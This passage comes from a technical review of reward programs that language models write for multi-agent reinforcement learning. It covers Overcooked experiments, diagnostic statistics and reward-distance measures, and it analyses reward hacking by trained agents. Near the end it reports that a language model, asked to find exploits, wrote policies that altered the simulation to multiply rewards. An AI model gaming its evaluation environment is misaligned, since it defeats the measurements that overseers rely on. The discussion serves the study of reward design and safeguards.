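| | MAPPO | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.84, 0.55 | 0.85, 0.58 | 0.98, 0.72 |

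Shaping does not always help, even in this restricted form. With QMIX on the 10 × 10 map, the hand-picked setting reached a maximum of 0.76, compared with 0.85 without shaping. The runs with shaping had a standard deviation of 0.09, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The setting may have drawn the team towards the wrong states early in training.

*LLM-ALSO* raised the maximum return most with MAPPO on the 15 × 15 map, from 0.75 to 0.98. On the smaller maps, most teams reached 1.00 with any reward, so only the speed of learning could improve. The largest gain on those maps was with QMIX on the simplest task, where the average return rose from 0.47 to 0.83. QMIX failed with every reward on the 15 × 15 map, so it evidently could not use even a better shaping reward there.

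The trials seem to matter more than the second language model. On the 10 × 10 map with QMIX, a version with one language model but the same trials reached a maximum of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the full system, although its average was lower (0.26 compared with 0.32). Part of the benefit may also come from selecting teams, since training continues from the copy that did best, and that copy may have had a better reward or just better luck. The trials also require extra computation.

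### Is hand-written reward design becoming obsolete?

In *The End of Reward Engineering* (January 2026), Su, Sun and Yu argue that people will soon no longer need to write reward functions for teams by hand. They expect people to describe the goal in ordinary language, and language models to turn that description into rewards and adjust them as the agents learn. They argue that a description such as "minimise collisions while maximising throughput" applies equally to 2 robots or 20, whereas hand-tuned weights may not.

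Their main evidence comes from *Eureka* and other work on single robots, and from the training of language models. They concede that direct demonstrations with multiple agents "remain limited". They propose five experiments to test their claims but have not run them. One would compare generated and expert-written rewards on difficult team tasks. They write that the shift would be premature for teams if generated rewards consistently did worse, even after revision.

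PCRD comes close to making that comparison, and its results mostly support their prediction. It also uses more agents than the 2 to 10 they describe as typical of current demonstrations, as do the 30-agent experiments in *LAMARL* and *Latent Reward*. But none of these systems works from a description of the goal alone.

PCRD's designers gave the model background knowledge that was not clear from the code, such as the conditions under which trucks form a platoon. They also specified the reward's format and the score that the search should improve. For the scenarios where only platooning counted, they explicitly told the model to ignore time, because it tended to include delays in the reward. The best first draft still included a time term in one of these scenarios, the one where PCRD ended up behind the experts.

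*LAMARL* depends even more on human preparation. Its prompt includes guiding questions and ready-made helper functions. In 200 trials with the full prompt, OpenAI's o1-preview model produced a usable policy and reward 68.5% of the time. Without the guiding questions, the rate fell to 40%, and without the helper functions it fell to 2.5%. Zhu and colleagues counted an output as usable if its logic matched a solution they had already judged correct, so other valid solutions might have counted as failures. Even so, the drop to 2.5% is hard to reconcile with their description of the method as fully autonomous.

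In Lin and colleagues' rescue task, one agent heals victims and the other clears rubble. The researchers told the model in the prompt which piece of rubble blocked the only way to a victim, and that the healer should first help the victims it could already reach. The model had to apply this plan to each situation but did not have to discover it. For *LLM-ALSO*, people wrote all six components of the potential specifically for foraging. Tasks set in a kitchen or a truck network would need new components, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how well the components capture the task.

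Su, Sun and Yu expect a period in which language models write the first version of a reward and engineers refine it. In these systems, engineers do much of their work earlier, when they choose the facts, helper functions and components the model will use.

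## How does incentive-aware reward search work, and what did it achieve?

The searches in *LERO* and PCRD revise a reward program based on the team's performance. Urgun and Gungor's search, from March 2026, also measures how each program divides reward among the agents, and gives the language model these measurements along with the team's score. A low score alone does not show whether a program rewards one cook much more than the other.

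### From simulator data to a reward

After every step, the simulator produces a record of what happened as well as the new state. A fixed function called the feature map, φ, turns this record, the joint action and the states before and after the step into a list of numbers:

x_t = φ(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1), info_t).

A reward program p takes this list and the task reward for the step, and returns one number for each agent:

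(r_aux,1(t), …, r_aux,n(t)) = p(x_t, r_task(t)).

The training code multiplies each number by the weight λ and adds it to the task reward that all the agents share.

In Forced Coordination, the list might contain the number of onions on the shared counter before and after the step, the item each cook holds, and each cook's distance from the pot. When the first cook puts an onion on the counter, the program could return 1 for that cook and 0 for its partner. With λ = 0.5, the first cook would train on a reward of 0.5 for that step.

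The feature map limits what a program can reward. Suppose the features include the number of onions in the pot but nothing about what the cooks hold or do. In Cramped Room, where both cooks can reach the pot, the program could detect a new onion but not which cook added it, so it could not reward that cook alone.

The programs also have no memory, so they cannot restrict a bonus to the first onion a cook picks up in an episode unless the features count earlier pickups. They can still stop a cook from gaining points by repeatedly picking up and putting down an onion. A program can take the points back when the cook puts the onion down, because the features of a single step can show that action. In the later *GARDEN* study, Urgun gave the programs a small memory that resets at the start of each episode.

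A program can also respond to deliveries, since the task reward is one of its inputs. In Forced Coordination, it could give the cook with the onions an extra reward whenever its partner serves a soup.

### The validity envelope

The system checks every reward program before training a team on it, because a training run takes far more compute than a check. Urgun and Gungor call these checks the validity envelope.

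A program must accept the specified inputs and return the specified outputs. One that returns a single total for two cooks fails because the system has no way to divide the total between them. The program must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. A random bonus would add noise that the critic cannot predict and make it harder for agents to learn which actions earned the reward.

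The system clips the outputs to fixed bounds at each step, but it doesn't limit their total over an episode. If the upper bound were 1 point and λ were 1, a cook could still collect 200 points in 200 steps, as much as it would get for ten soups.

Finally, the program must keep running when an entry is missing from the simulator's record. For instance, some simulators might list a delivery only on the steps when one happens. A program can handle this by treating a missing entry as zero, but this can hide mistakes. If the language model misspells an entry's name, the program reads zero at every step without raising an error, and the term that depends on that entry never has any effect.

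When a program has a syntax error or crashes, the system sends the error message to the language model and asks for a correction. It rejects the program after a limited number of failed attempts, so a round can produce fewer trained teams than programs.

Urgun and Gungor write that the envelope also "discourages exploitable proxies", meaning rewards that a team can collect without doing the task. Clipping does reduce the reward from the most extreme exploits. But a program that creates the onion loop can pass every check, because the checks only test whether the code works, and the loophole is in what the code rewards. The system would have to run the program on a sequence of steps that contains the loop to find it before training.

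### The search loop

The whole search fits in a few lines:

```
archive = empty

for generation = 1 to 2:
    context = task description, available simulator data,
              required inputs and outputs, summary of archive
    ask the language model for K programs, given context

    for each program:
        check it, and try to repair it if it fails
        if it passes:
            train a new team on task reward + λ * program's reward
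            score = average task return of the trained team
            diagnostics = statistics from the team's episodes
            add program, score and diagnostics to archive

return the program with the highest score in archive
```

The model writes all K programs of a generation from the same context, so it cannot use the results of one to improve another in that generation. The context for the second generation includes a summary of the first generation's programs and results.

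Every team starts from random network weights and trains with MAPPO, using the same settings and fixed computing budget. Starting afresh makes the comparison between rewards cleaner, because each team learns everything under a single reward program. *LLM-ALSO* instead continues training from the best-performing copy of the team, so its later rewards benefit from skills learned under earlier ones.

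The search ran for two generations on each layout, compared with five rounds in *Eureka*.

The diagnostics measure how unequally the program divides its auxiliary reward between the agents, whether the agents tend to receive it at the same moments, and how strongly their actions depend on each other. They influence which programs the language model writes, but the search selects a program by task return alone. Suppose a program in the archive for Forced Coordination gives nearly all its auxiliary reward to the cook with the pots. The language model could respond by adding a reward for the other cook's handovers. If the revised program divides its reward more evenly but its team serves fewer soups, it ranks below the original.

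Urgun and Gungor do not name the language model, print any of the generated programs or give the value of λ. Readers therefore cannot check the winning programs for loopholes or tell how large the auxiliary rewards were compared with the 20 points for a soup.

### Results on four layouts

The table compares the selected team from each generation with a baseline team trained with MAPPO on the task reward alone. Figures after ± are standard deviations over evaluation episodes. An invalid delivery is one that earns no points.

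| Layout | Measure per episode | Baseline | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Task return | 148 ± 39 | 180 ± 25 | 188 ± 10 |
| | Deliveries | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| | Invalid deliveries | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Forced Coordination | Task return | 32 ± 14 | 55 ± 26 | 103 ± 29 |
| | Deliveries | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| | Invalid deliveries | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
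| Coordination Ring | Task return | 13 ± 5 | 102 ± 28 | 153 ± 24 |
| | Deliveries | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| | Invalid deliveries | 11.30 | 3.50 | 0.85 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Task return | 231 ± 38 | 322 ± 36 | 381 ± 25 |
| | Deliveries | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |
| | Invalid deliveries | 6.15 | 3.45 | 1.55 |

The second-generation team beat the baseline on every layout. Its return was 27% higher in Cramped Room, 65% higher in Asymmetric Advantages and more than three times as high in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, it served more than seven soups per episode, compared with less than one for the baseline.

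Urgun and Gungor attribute the baseline's poor results in Forced Coordination and Coordination Ring to deadlocks, badly timed passing and failed handovers. To do well in Coordination Ring, a team also needs to use both pots at once, according to *MARS-RA* (2026). The baseline team made more than 11 invalid deliveries per episode there, so it often reached the serving area but hardly ever with a soup that counted.

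The second generation's best team also did better than the first's on all four layouts. Some of this could be luck. If the feedback had been useless, the second generation would have been another batch of attempts of the same quality, and its best team would have done better about half the time. The chance of that happening on all four layouts is 1 in 16. The improvement is therefore modest evidence that revision helped, and the jump from 55 to 103 in Forced Coordination makes that evidence somewhat stronger.

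### Figures that do not fit together

In 11 of the 12 results, the task return is exactly 20 times the number of deliveries, as the rules require. The exception is the baseline in Coordination Ring, where the return is listed as 13 but 0.15 deliveries should give 3.

Urgun and Gungor also write that deliveries on this layout rose nearly twelve-fold, from 0.15 to 7.65, but those figures give a 51-fold increase. The return did rise nearly twelve-fold, from 13 to 153. The 0.15 may be a misprint for 0.65, which would match the return of 13 and make the increase in deliveries 11.8-fold.

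However, the standard deviation of 5 is too small for either average. Every episode scores a multiple of 20, so an average of 13 requires a standard deviation of at least 9.5, and an average of 3 requires at least 7.1. The correct values are uncertain, but with either average, the baseline served less than one soup per episode on average.

The highest scores could not have come from 200-step episodes under the game's standard rules. A pot cooks one soup at a time, and each soup takes 20 steps. Cooking ten soups in one pot would take all 200 steps, leaving no time to fill the pot or serve the last soup, so one pot can supply at most nine.

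*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes one pot in Cramped Room and two in Asymmetric Advantages, and *CooT* (2025) also describes two in the latter. The limits for 200 steps are therefore 9 and 18 soups, but the reported averages are higher, at 9.40 and 19.05.

Either the evaluation episodes were longer than 200 steps, or the soups cooked faster than usual. Carroll and colleagues used episodes of 400 steps, as did Urgun in *GARDEN*. Episodes of that length would raise the limits to 19 and 38 soups and make all the results possible.

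The rewards can still be compared with each other if all the teams played under the same conditions, but the scores cannot be compared with those from other studies until those conditions are known. Points per step also depend on the episode length. If the episodes lasted 400 steps, the best Cramped Room team earned 0.47 points per step instead of the 0.94 that 200 steps would imply, which would make the onion loop's 1.5 points per step even more attractive.

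### What the teams were compared with

The baseline had no auxiliary reward, although Overcooked comes with one. This makes the baseline very easy to beat on some layouts. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports that ordinary PPO without shaping could not learn Forced Coordination within a million steps. Its experiments therefore added half of the game's own shaping reward to each cook's reward.

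The results therefore show that the generated rewards were better than no shaping, but not that they were better than native shaping, the rewards people had already written. A designer choosing a method would want to know how the search compares with native shaping, which is ready to use, whereas the search needs a language model and a separate training run for every program it tests. In *GARDEN*, Urgun did use native shaping as the baseline.

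The gap may also depend on the fixed training budget. Auxiliary reward mainly helps a team learn sooner, so a short budget favours it. A team without shaping that performs poorly when the budget runs out may be permanently stuck or just slow to learn. Urgun and Gungor describe some baseline teams as settling early on poor behaviour, which suggests that more training would not always have helped. In Cramped Room, though, the baseline reached 79% of the best team's return, and longer training might have closed much of the remaining gap.

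### One team per reward

The standard deviations in the table describe how much a trained team's score varied between episodes. For example, the second-generation team in Cramped Room scored 188 ± 10, an average of 9.4 soups. Because soups are counted in whole numbers, the spread could not be much smaller with that average, so the team must have served nine or ten soups in nearly every episode. The standard deviations do not show whether another team trained on the same program would do as well.

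That second kind of variation can be large. Two cooks in Coordination Ring may settle early on a direction, or they may block each other for most of the training run. In *GARDEN*, Urgun trained ten teams on each reward, and their returns on the two Overcooked layouts used for the final test had standard deviations of about 11% to 33% of the average. This is only a rough guide because the layouts and training budgets differed. Variation of that size could easily explain the increase from 180 to 188 in Cramped Room, and perhaps much of the 27% gain over the baseline. It could hardly explain the results in Coordination Ring, and probably not the tripled return in Forced Coordination.

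Urgun and Gungor call the improvements in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages statistically significant. A test based on evaluation episodes could show that one particular team is better than another, but not that one reward is better. More episodes would only measure the same teams more precisely. Giving every training run the same random seed would not solve the problem either, since different rewards soon lead the agents to different experiences.

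The remedy is to train several teams on each reward. Carroll and colleagues did this in the original Overcooked study, using five seeds and reporting the variation between them. Repeated training is particularly important in a search, because picking the best of several single runs favours lucky ones.

### Whether the diagnostics helped

The diagnostics are the main new feature of the method, but it was never tested without them. One could test whether they help by running the same search twice, once with the diagnostics in the context and once with only the task returns. Urgun and Gungor credit the improvement in Forced Coordination to the model's use of the diagnostic feedback, but the context also included the earlier programs and their returns. The model might have improved the rewards just as much from those alone.

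In *Eureka*, results for single robots got worse without the term-by-term summary, so detailed feedback plausibly helps with teams too. But that summary shows fairly directly which line of code needs work, while the diagnostics are less specific. If one cook receives most of the auxiliary reward, several terms could be responsible, and the imbalance might not be a fault if the layout gives the cooks unequal roles.

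A fair test would also need several searches in each condition, because the language model's proposals vary and a single good one can decide the outcome of a search that lasts only two generations.

### Does selection by task return prevent reward hacking?

Urgun and Gungor write that accepting programs based only on task return "is intended to limit proxy optimization effects", in which agents earn high auxiliary reward without succeeding at the task. Elsewhere they go further and describe separating the diagnostics from the final selection as "preventing the emergence of reward-hacking". How well the selection rule protects against reward hacking depends on where the hacking happens.

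The rule does stop a program from winning just because it gives large bonuses. Suppose program A rewards a cook for picking up onions. Its team collects 150 points of auxiliary reward in an episode and serves one soup, worth 20 points, for a total of 170. Program B's team collects 40 points of auxiliary reward and serves five soups, for a total of 140. Ranking by total reward would select A, but ranking by task return selects B, by 100 points to 20. This safeguard is important when a language model writes the rewards, because otherwise the easiest way to improve a program's score would be to make its bonuses larger.

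But selection comes after training, and by then A's team has already learned the onion loop. The agents train on the task reward plus the program's reward, and the rule that ranks the programs plays no part in this. If a program has a loophole that gives a high reward, the agents may well find it. The rule can then reject the result but not repair it, so the training run is wasted.

The rule also compares only the programs it has, so if all the programs in a generation contain loopholes, it selects the one that does the least damage. For example, Program B's team may serve five soups while one cook spends a quarter of its time collecting easy bonuses. If the other teams serve four soups or fewer, the rule selects B, and B's return of 100 doesn't show that a corrected version might have reached 140. The diagnostics might reveal the problem if that cook received an unusual share of the reward,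 but they would be less likely to if both cooks used the loophole equally.

Another weakness is that when the task reward itself is faulty, the search selects for the fault. Osei's cleaning robot, for example, learned to cover dirt with a rug because its sensor detected only visible dirt. A search that used that sensor for its task return would have favoured whichever reward program most reliably led the robot to hide dirt. Trying more programs would make the problem worse by giving the search more chances to find such a program.

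Overcooked's task reward has no obvious flaw of this kind, but it counts only soups. In Forced Coordination, invalid deliveries rose from 0.80 per episode for the baseline to 1.25 in the first generation, while the task return rose from 32 to 55. In Cramped Room, they rose from 0.25 to 0.75 between the two generations, and the return still went up. This does not matter if the designer only wants as many soups as possible. If the designer also wants to avoid wasting food, the task reward needs a penalty for waste, because otherwise the selection rule will not account for it.

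The task return also depends on who the partner is. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together and much worse with a model of human play. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, such agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent waited for soup from the top one. Urgun and Gungor's search evaluates each team with the partners it trained with, so it can still select a reward program that produces this habit.

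## What do the incentive diagnostics measure?

If a team performs poorly in Forced Coordination, its reward program may have given one cook too little guidance or rewarded both cooks for the wrong things. Urgun and Gungor give the language model three statistics meant to help it identify such problems. Payoff imbalance and incentive alignment describe the auxiliary reward, and action coupling describes what the agents do. All three compare the agents with each other rather than the reward with the task.

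### Payoff imbalance

For each agent i, the system adds up the discounted auxiliary reward over an episode:

S_i = Σ_t γ^t · r_aux,i(t).

For two agents, the payoff imbalance is

Δ = |S_1 − S_2| / (|S_1| + |S_2|).

If the cooks collect 8 and 2 points, Δ = 6/10 = 0.6. Δ is 0 if their totals are equal and 1 if one cook gets everything. For n agents, the formula adds up the differences between all pairs and divides the result by (n − 1) times the sum of |S_i|, which keeps Δ between 0 and 1. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

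In Forced Coordination, Overcooked's native shaping gives 14 points per soup to one cook and 3 to the other, so Δ is about 0.65 without discounting. Δ can help here by revealing this imbalance, a problem that the task return alone would not show. But Δ would also fall to zero if the second cook got another 11 points per soup just for picking up onions.

Δ also does not measure the size of the rewards. Totals of 1 and 0 give the same value as totals of 100 and 0, and two cooks who each lose 50 points in penalties count as perfectly balanced.

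Rewards that cancel over an episode don't show up in Δ either. With potential-based shaping, each cook's shaping rewards sum to −Φ_i(s_0) if its potential is zero at the end. If both cooks start empty-handed with a potential of zero, both sums are zero and so is Δ, even if one cook gets feedback at nearly every step and the other gets none.

### Incentive alignment

Incentive alignment, ρ, is the Pearson correlation between two agents' auxiliary rewards over the steps of an episode. In larger teams, it is the average correlation over all pairs of agents. Urgun and Gungor interpret values near 1 as a sign that the rewards reinforce each other, and values near or below zero as a possible sign that the incentives are decoupled or in conflict.

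Suppose a program gives both cooks 3 points whenever either picks up an onion. Their rewards are identical at every step, so ρ = 1 and Δ = 0, which look ideal. The cooks can still use the onion loop to earn points, and now one cook can earn them for both.

A useful reward can also have a low ρ. In Forced Coordination, a program might give one cook 3 points for putting an onion on the shared counter and the other 3 points for putting it in the pot. These events happen on different steps, so if each cook receives its points on one step in every k, the correlation between their rewards is −1/(k − 1), or about −0.11 for k = 10.

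Now suppose that two cooks in Cramped Room race to the pot, and only the one who adds the onion gets 3 points. If each wins once every ten steps, ρ is again −0.11. Without discounting, Δ is zero in both cases. Each statistic therefore has the same value for a reward that supports a handover and a reward that makes the cooks compete.

A language model that aims for a high ρ and a low Δ can easily get both by writing a program that gives every agent the same reward. Such a program loses the main advantage of reward programs for teams, which is that they can reward each agent for its own contribution. Selection by task return would reject it if a better program were available, but the diagnostics would still have made the model more likely to write it.

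*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example where it matters which agent gets which incentive. In a one-step game, two agents get the best team return, −1.5, by choosing actions of 1/2 and −1/2. Two additional objectives pull the agents towards +1 and −1. With suitable weights for each agent, the pair reaches the best return, whereas the best shared weights give about −1.56. If the agents swap their individual weights, they get stuck at a return of −1.75. The swap changes neither the average of the weights nor how much they differ, so a statistic based only on those two quantities would not reveal the problem.

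The value of ρ depends on the team as well as the reward program. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) notes that the correlation between two agents' rewards depends on which states and actions are sampled. A team that has learned to hand over onions triggers different parts of a program than a team that hasn't, so ρ can differ between two teams trained on the same code.

Two properties of ρ make it harder to interpret. If an agent's auxiliary reward never changes, its standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined. This includes the most unequal case, in which one agent never receives anything. For n agents, the average correlation cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), so −0.3 is a moderate value for two agents but close to the minimum for four.

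### Action coupling

Action coupling is the normalised mutual information between the agents' actions,

NMI = I(A_1; A_2) / √(H(A_1) · H(A_2)).

The entropy H measures how unpredictable an agent's actions are. The mutual information I measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. NMI is 0 if the actions are independent and 1 if each action fully determines the other. For larger teams, Urgun and Gungor again average over all pairs.

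Suppose each cook either interacts with an object or moves, and the two do so on the following shares of all steps.

| | Second cook interacts | Second cook moves |
|---|---|---|
| First cook interacts | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| First cook moves | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Each cook interacts half the time, so each entropy is 1 bit. If the actions were independent, every cell would be 0.25. The mutual information is

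2 × 0.41 × log₂(0.41/0.25) + 2 × 0.09 × log₂(0.09/0.25) ≈ 0.32 bits,

and so the NMI is also 0.32.

Two cooks who ignore each other can also produce this table, though it might look like teamwork. Suppose that on half of the steps both stand next to something useful, and each independently interacts with probability 0.9. On the other half, neither does, and each independently interacts with probability 0.1. Both then interact on (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41 of all steps. The coupling arises only because their circumstances change together.

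Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when agents choose their actions separately, based only on the state, the mutual information between simultaneous actions is zero in any given state. Urgun and Gungor's cooks appear to meet this condition, since both see the whole kitchen and their networks have no memory. If they do, any coupling in the pooled data must come from changes in the state.

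Such coupling can still reflect coordination, because the state includes the partner's position and a cook may step aside for an approaching partner. Urgun and Gungor interpret higher coupling as agents learning to take their partner's actions into account, but NMI does not distinguish this from both cooks responding to the same pot. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) similarly warns that mutual information between agents' internal representations can reflect direct interaction, a common input or both.

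Strong coupling can also accompany bad teamwork. Two cooks who keep blocking each other in a corridor by stepping to the same side have an NMI of 1 if each one's move always predicts the other's. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem in a game where two agents earn 11, 7 or 5 points, depending on which target they rescue together. Under two methods that maximise dependence between agents, the dependence could be at least as strong when the agents rescued a worse target as when they rescued the best one. Agents trained with these methods were more likely to settle for a worse target than agents trained with *PMIC*'s own method, which strengthens dependence only in the more successful episodes.

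Other measures better capture how an agent responds to its partner. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) uses the mutual information between one agent's action and the other's next action. The delay leaves time for a response, although a shared cause can still affect both actions. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures how much an agent's action affects another agent's next state, given the current situation. This is closer to causal influence, but influence isn't always helpful, since a cook who blocks a doorway also strongly influences its partner.

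### How the statistics changed during the search

Action coupling rose over the generations in all four layouts. Incentive alignment rose in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages. For Forced Coordination, Urgun and Gungor emphasise a substantial fall in payoff imbalance. They show the values only in plots. The result for Forced Coordination makes sense because a reward for handovers should give both cooks some guidance, though not necessarily at the same time.

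The evidence for these trends is thin. Each generation had four programs per layout, and the averages include only programs whose teams passed a minimum task return. Adding or removing one program could therefore change an average considerably.

The baseline values are even harder to interpret because the baseline team had no auxiliary reward, so both of its totals are zero. The formula then gives Δ = 0, which means perfect balance, and ρ is undefined. But the plots run from the baseline to the second generation, and Urgun and Gungor do not explain how they obtained baseline values for these two statistics.

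They might have used the task reward, but both cooks receive the same one, so ρ would be 1 and could not rise. They might instead have calculated the native shaping that the baseline team would have received, but then the change from the baseline to the first generation would compare two different kinds of reward. For Δ and ρ, only the change between the first and second generations has a clear meaning. Action coupling does not have this problem because it depends only on what the agents do.

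### Measures that compare a reward with the task

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a way to compare two rewards without training an agent. Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

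where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If a potential raises the reward for entering s′, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is

√((1 − correlation)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

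A designer could use EPIC to compare the training reward, r_task + λ·r_aux, with the task reward alone. In theory, a bonus for picking up an onion would increase the distance, but a potential-based version that takes the points back when the cook drops the onion would not. The distance measures how far a reward departs from the task, not how well a team can learn from it. For example, an auxiliary reward program that always returns zero has a distance of zero but doesn't help the team learn.

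The EPIC distance also depends on which transitions are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It matched the true reward except near one rarely visited place, where it gave more reward than the real goal did. With samples from random behaviour, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a learned reward. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while those trained on the learned reward scored −5.5, almost as well as with the true reward. When the sample also included expert behaviour, which often got past the maze's wall, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. EPIC could likewise miss an onion loop if nobody in the sample picks up an onion.

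Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from training on the wrong reward, provided the sample covers what the trained agents do. *STARC* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a small distance must guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns policies can achieve. It proves that no measure of EPIC's type meets this standard. EPIC is also hard to apply to generated programs, because its formula uses transitions between random states. Many of these transitions are impossible in a kitchen, so the simulator would have no record of them to pass to the program. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies reward distances when the sample contains few of the possible transitions.

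Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare rankings of whole episodes instead. Their trajectory alignment coefficient checks whether a reward ranks pairs of episodes in the same order as a person does. If it agrees on P pairs and disagrees on Q, and there are no ties, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / (P + Q).

In one of their examples, a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing is worth 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is fairly high, (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67, even though the reward encourages dangerous driving.

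The same formula can compare two rewards, so a designer could test a reward program on recorded episodes. Suppose four episodes have task returns of 100, 60, 20 and 0, and training returns of 140, 90, 170 and 10. The third team collected easy bonuses and served only one soup, so the training returns put two of the six pairs in the wrong order. The coefficient is (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. This test needs episodes with different task returns, so the coefficient is undefined if no team has served a soup. A person could still rank those episodes by how close the teams came to serving one.

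Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. The practitioners chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The expert ranking of episodes in this study came from the task's own score. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the approach from choosing and tuning rewards to learning them.

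All of these measures are for a single agent. *STARC* lists the multi-agent case as future work, and no multi-agent version of EPIC or the alignment coefficient seems to have appeared since. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes closest, since it works with joint rewards, one for each agent, and uses a distance between sets of rewards. But its purpose is to infer rewards from behaviour, not to check an auxiliary reward against a known task.

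A natural first step would be to apply EPIC to each agent separately. This would ignore potential-based shaping even if the agents have different potentials, which is correct because Lu and colleagues proved that such shaping preserves the equilibria. But small distances would not guarantee that a team learns to cooperate. In the handover game with a bonus of b = 1 for collecting alone, each agent's EPIC distance from the task reward is only about 0.024 if all four joint actions count equally. Yet a pair learns to collect if its probability of handing over starts below b/20 = 0.05.

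### Does more feedback help a language model?

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, tested whether social statistics help a language model improve a team. The model wrote the agents' policies directly, as Python code, so there was no reward program and no training run. All ten agents ran the same code. After each attempt, the model saw its previous code and the average reward per agent. In one condition, it also saw four social metrics with short definitions:

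- Efficiency is the team's total reward per step.
- Equality shows how evenly the agents share the reward, with 1 meaning perfectly equal.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards, so it is higher if resources last.
- Peace is the average number of agents that rivals have not temporarily removed from the game.

In both conditions, the prompt included an instruction to maximise the average reward per agent. Efficiency adds no information to that score, because with ten agents and 1,000 steps it is the average reward divided by 100. Any benefit must therefore come from the other three metrics or from the definitions.

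Gallego used two games. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can temporarily remove rivals by firing at them. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and an agent loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam. Each model revised its code three times, and Gallego repeated each condition three times. The table shows average results, with the lowest and highest efficiency in brackets.

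| Game | Language model | Efficiency, score only | Efficiency, with social metrics | Equality, score only | Equality, with social metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 (3.39–3.56) | 3.53 (1.60–4.58) | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 (4.48–4.63) | 4.59 (4.50–4.65) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 (1.04–1.32) | 1.37 (1.16–1.73) | −0.47 | 0.09 |
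| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 (1.16–2.57) | 2.75 (1.44–3.49) | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The social metrics made almost no difference to average efficiency in Gathering. In Cleanup, efficiency rose by 20% with Claude and 54% with Gemini. The ranges overlap and there were only three repetitions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Gallego attributes the difference between the games to what he calls feedback aliasing, in which different failures produce the same score. A Cleanup team can earn too little because too few agents clean and the apples stop growing, or because too many clean, which lowers their reward. Both failures can give the same average reward, but they need opposite fixes. Low sustainability suggests too few cleaners, and low equality suggests too many. In the code that Gallego examined, a model given the social metrics increased the number of cleaners as pollution rose, while a model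 without them capped it at four of the ten agents.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The metrics' definitions may have worked as advice, for example by drawing attention to whether apples would last. Gallego tried to avoid such hints, but he didn't test for them by providing the definitions without the measured values. He also added all the metrics at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

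The result supports the general idea behind Urgun and Gungor's diagnostics more than their particular statistics. Gallego's metrics describe what happened in the game, including who received the reward that counted, while Δ and ρ describe only the auxiliary reward. Δ and ρ could still distinguish between some failures with the same task return, such as a program that gives one cook nothing and a program that rewards both cooks for a useless loop. The three statistics have not yet been tested directly, because the "fixed diagnostics" condition that Urgun later included in *GARDEN* used general training statistics such as losses and learning curves.

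Gallego found no sign of reward hacking in these experiments. In a separate test, he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, and it wrote five policies that altered the simulation instead of playing the game. The best increased the cheating agent's reward up to 59-fold. Some exploits also improved the social metrics because they benefited the other agents. One reached an efficiency of 5.99 in Cleanup, more than twice the best Cleanup average in the table. Extra metrics are therefore a weak safeguard if the code under test can change the simulation that produces them.

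## Does a generated reward work in settings it was not designed for?

Most of the searches described so far evaluated a reward only in the scenario the language model wrote it for. If the reward works nowhere else, every new kitchen or team size needs another search, with a training run for each candidate. Urgun's GARDEN, from October 2026, tests whether one reward program can work across a family of related scenarios, including some hidden during its design.

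### Transferring a reward instead of a policy

Suppose two cooks have learned to make soup together in one kitchen, and the designer now wants soup made in a different kitchen. The designer can reuse the trained policies or train new cooks with the old reward. A policy that learned to turn left after picking up an onion fails if the new pot is on the right. A reward of 3 points for putting an onion in a pot still makes sense, although the new cooks have to learn the route.

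Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Russell with the argument that even a slight change in how the environment responds to actions can make a policy unusable, while the reward remains valid.

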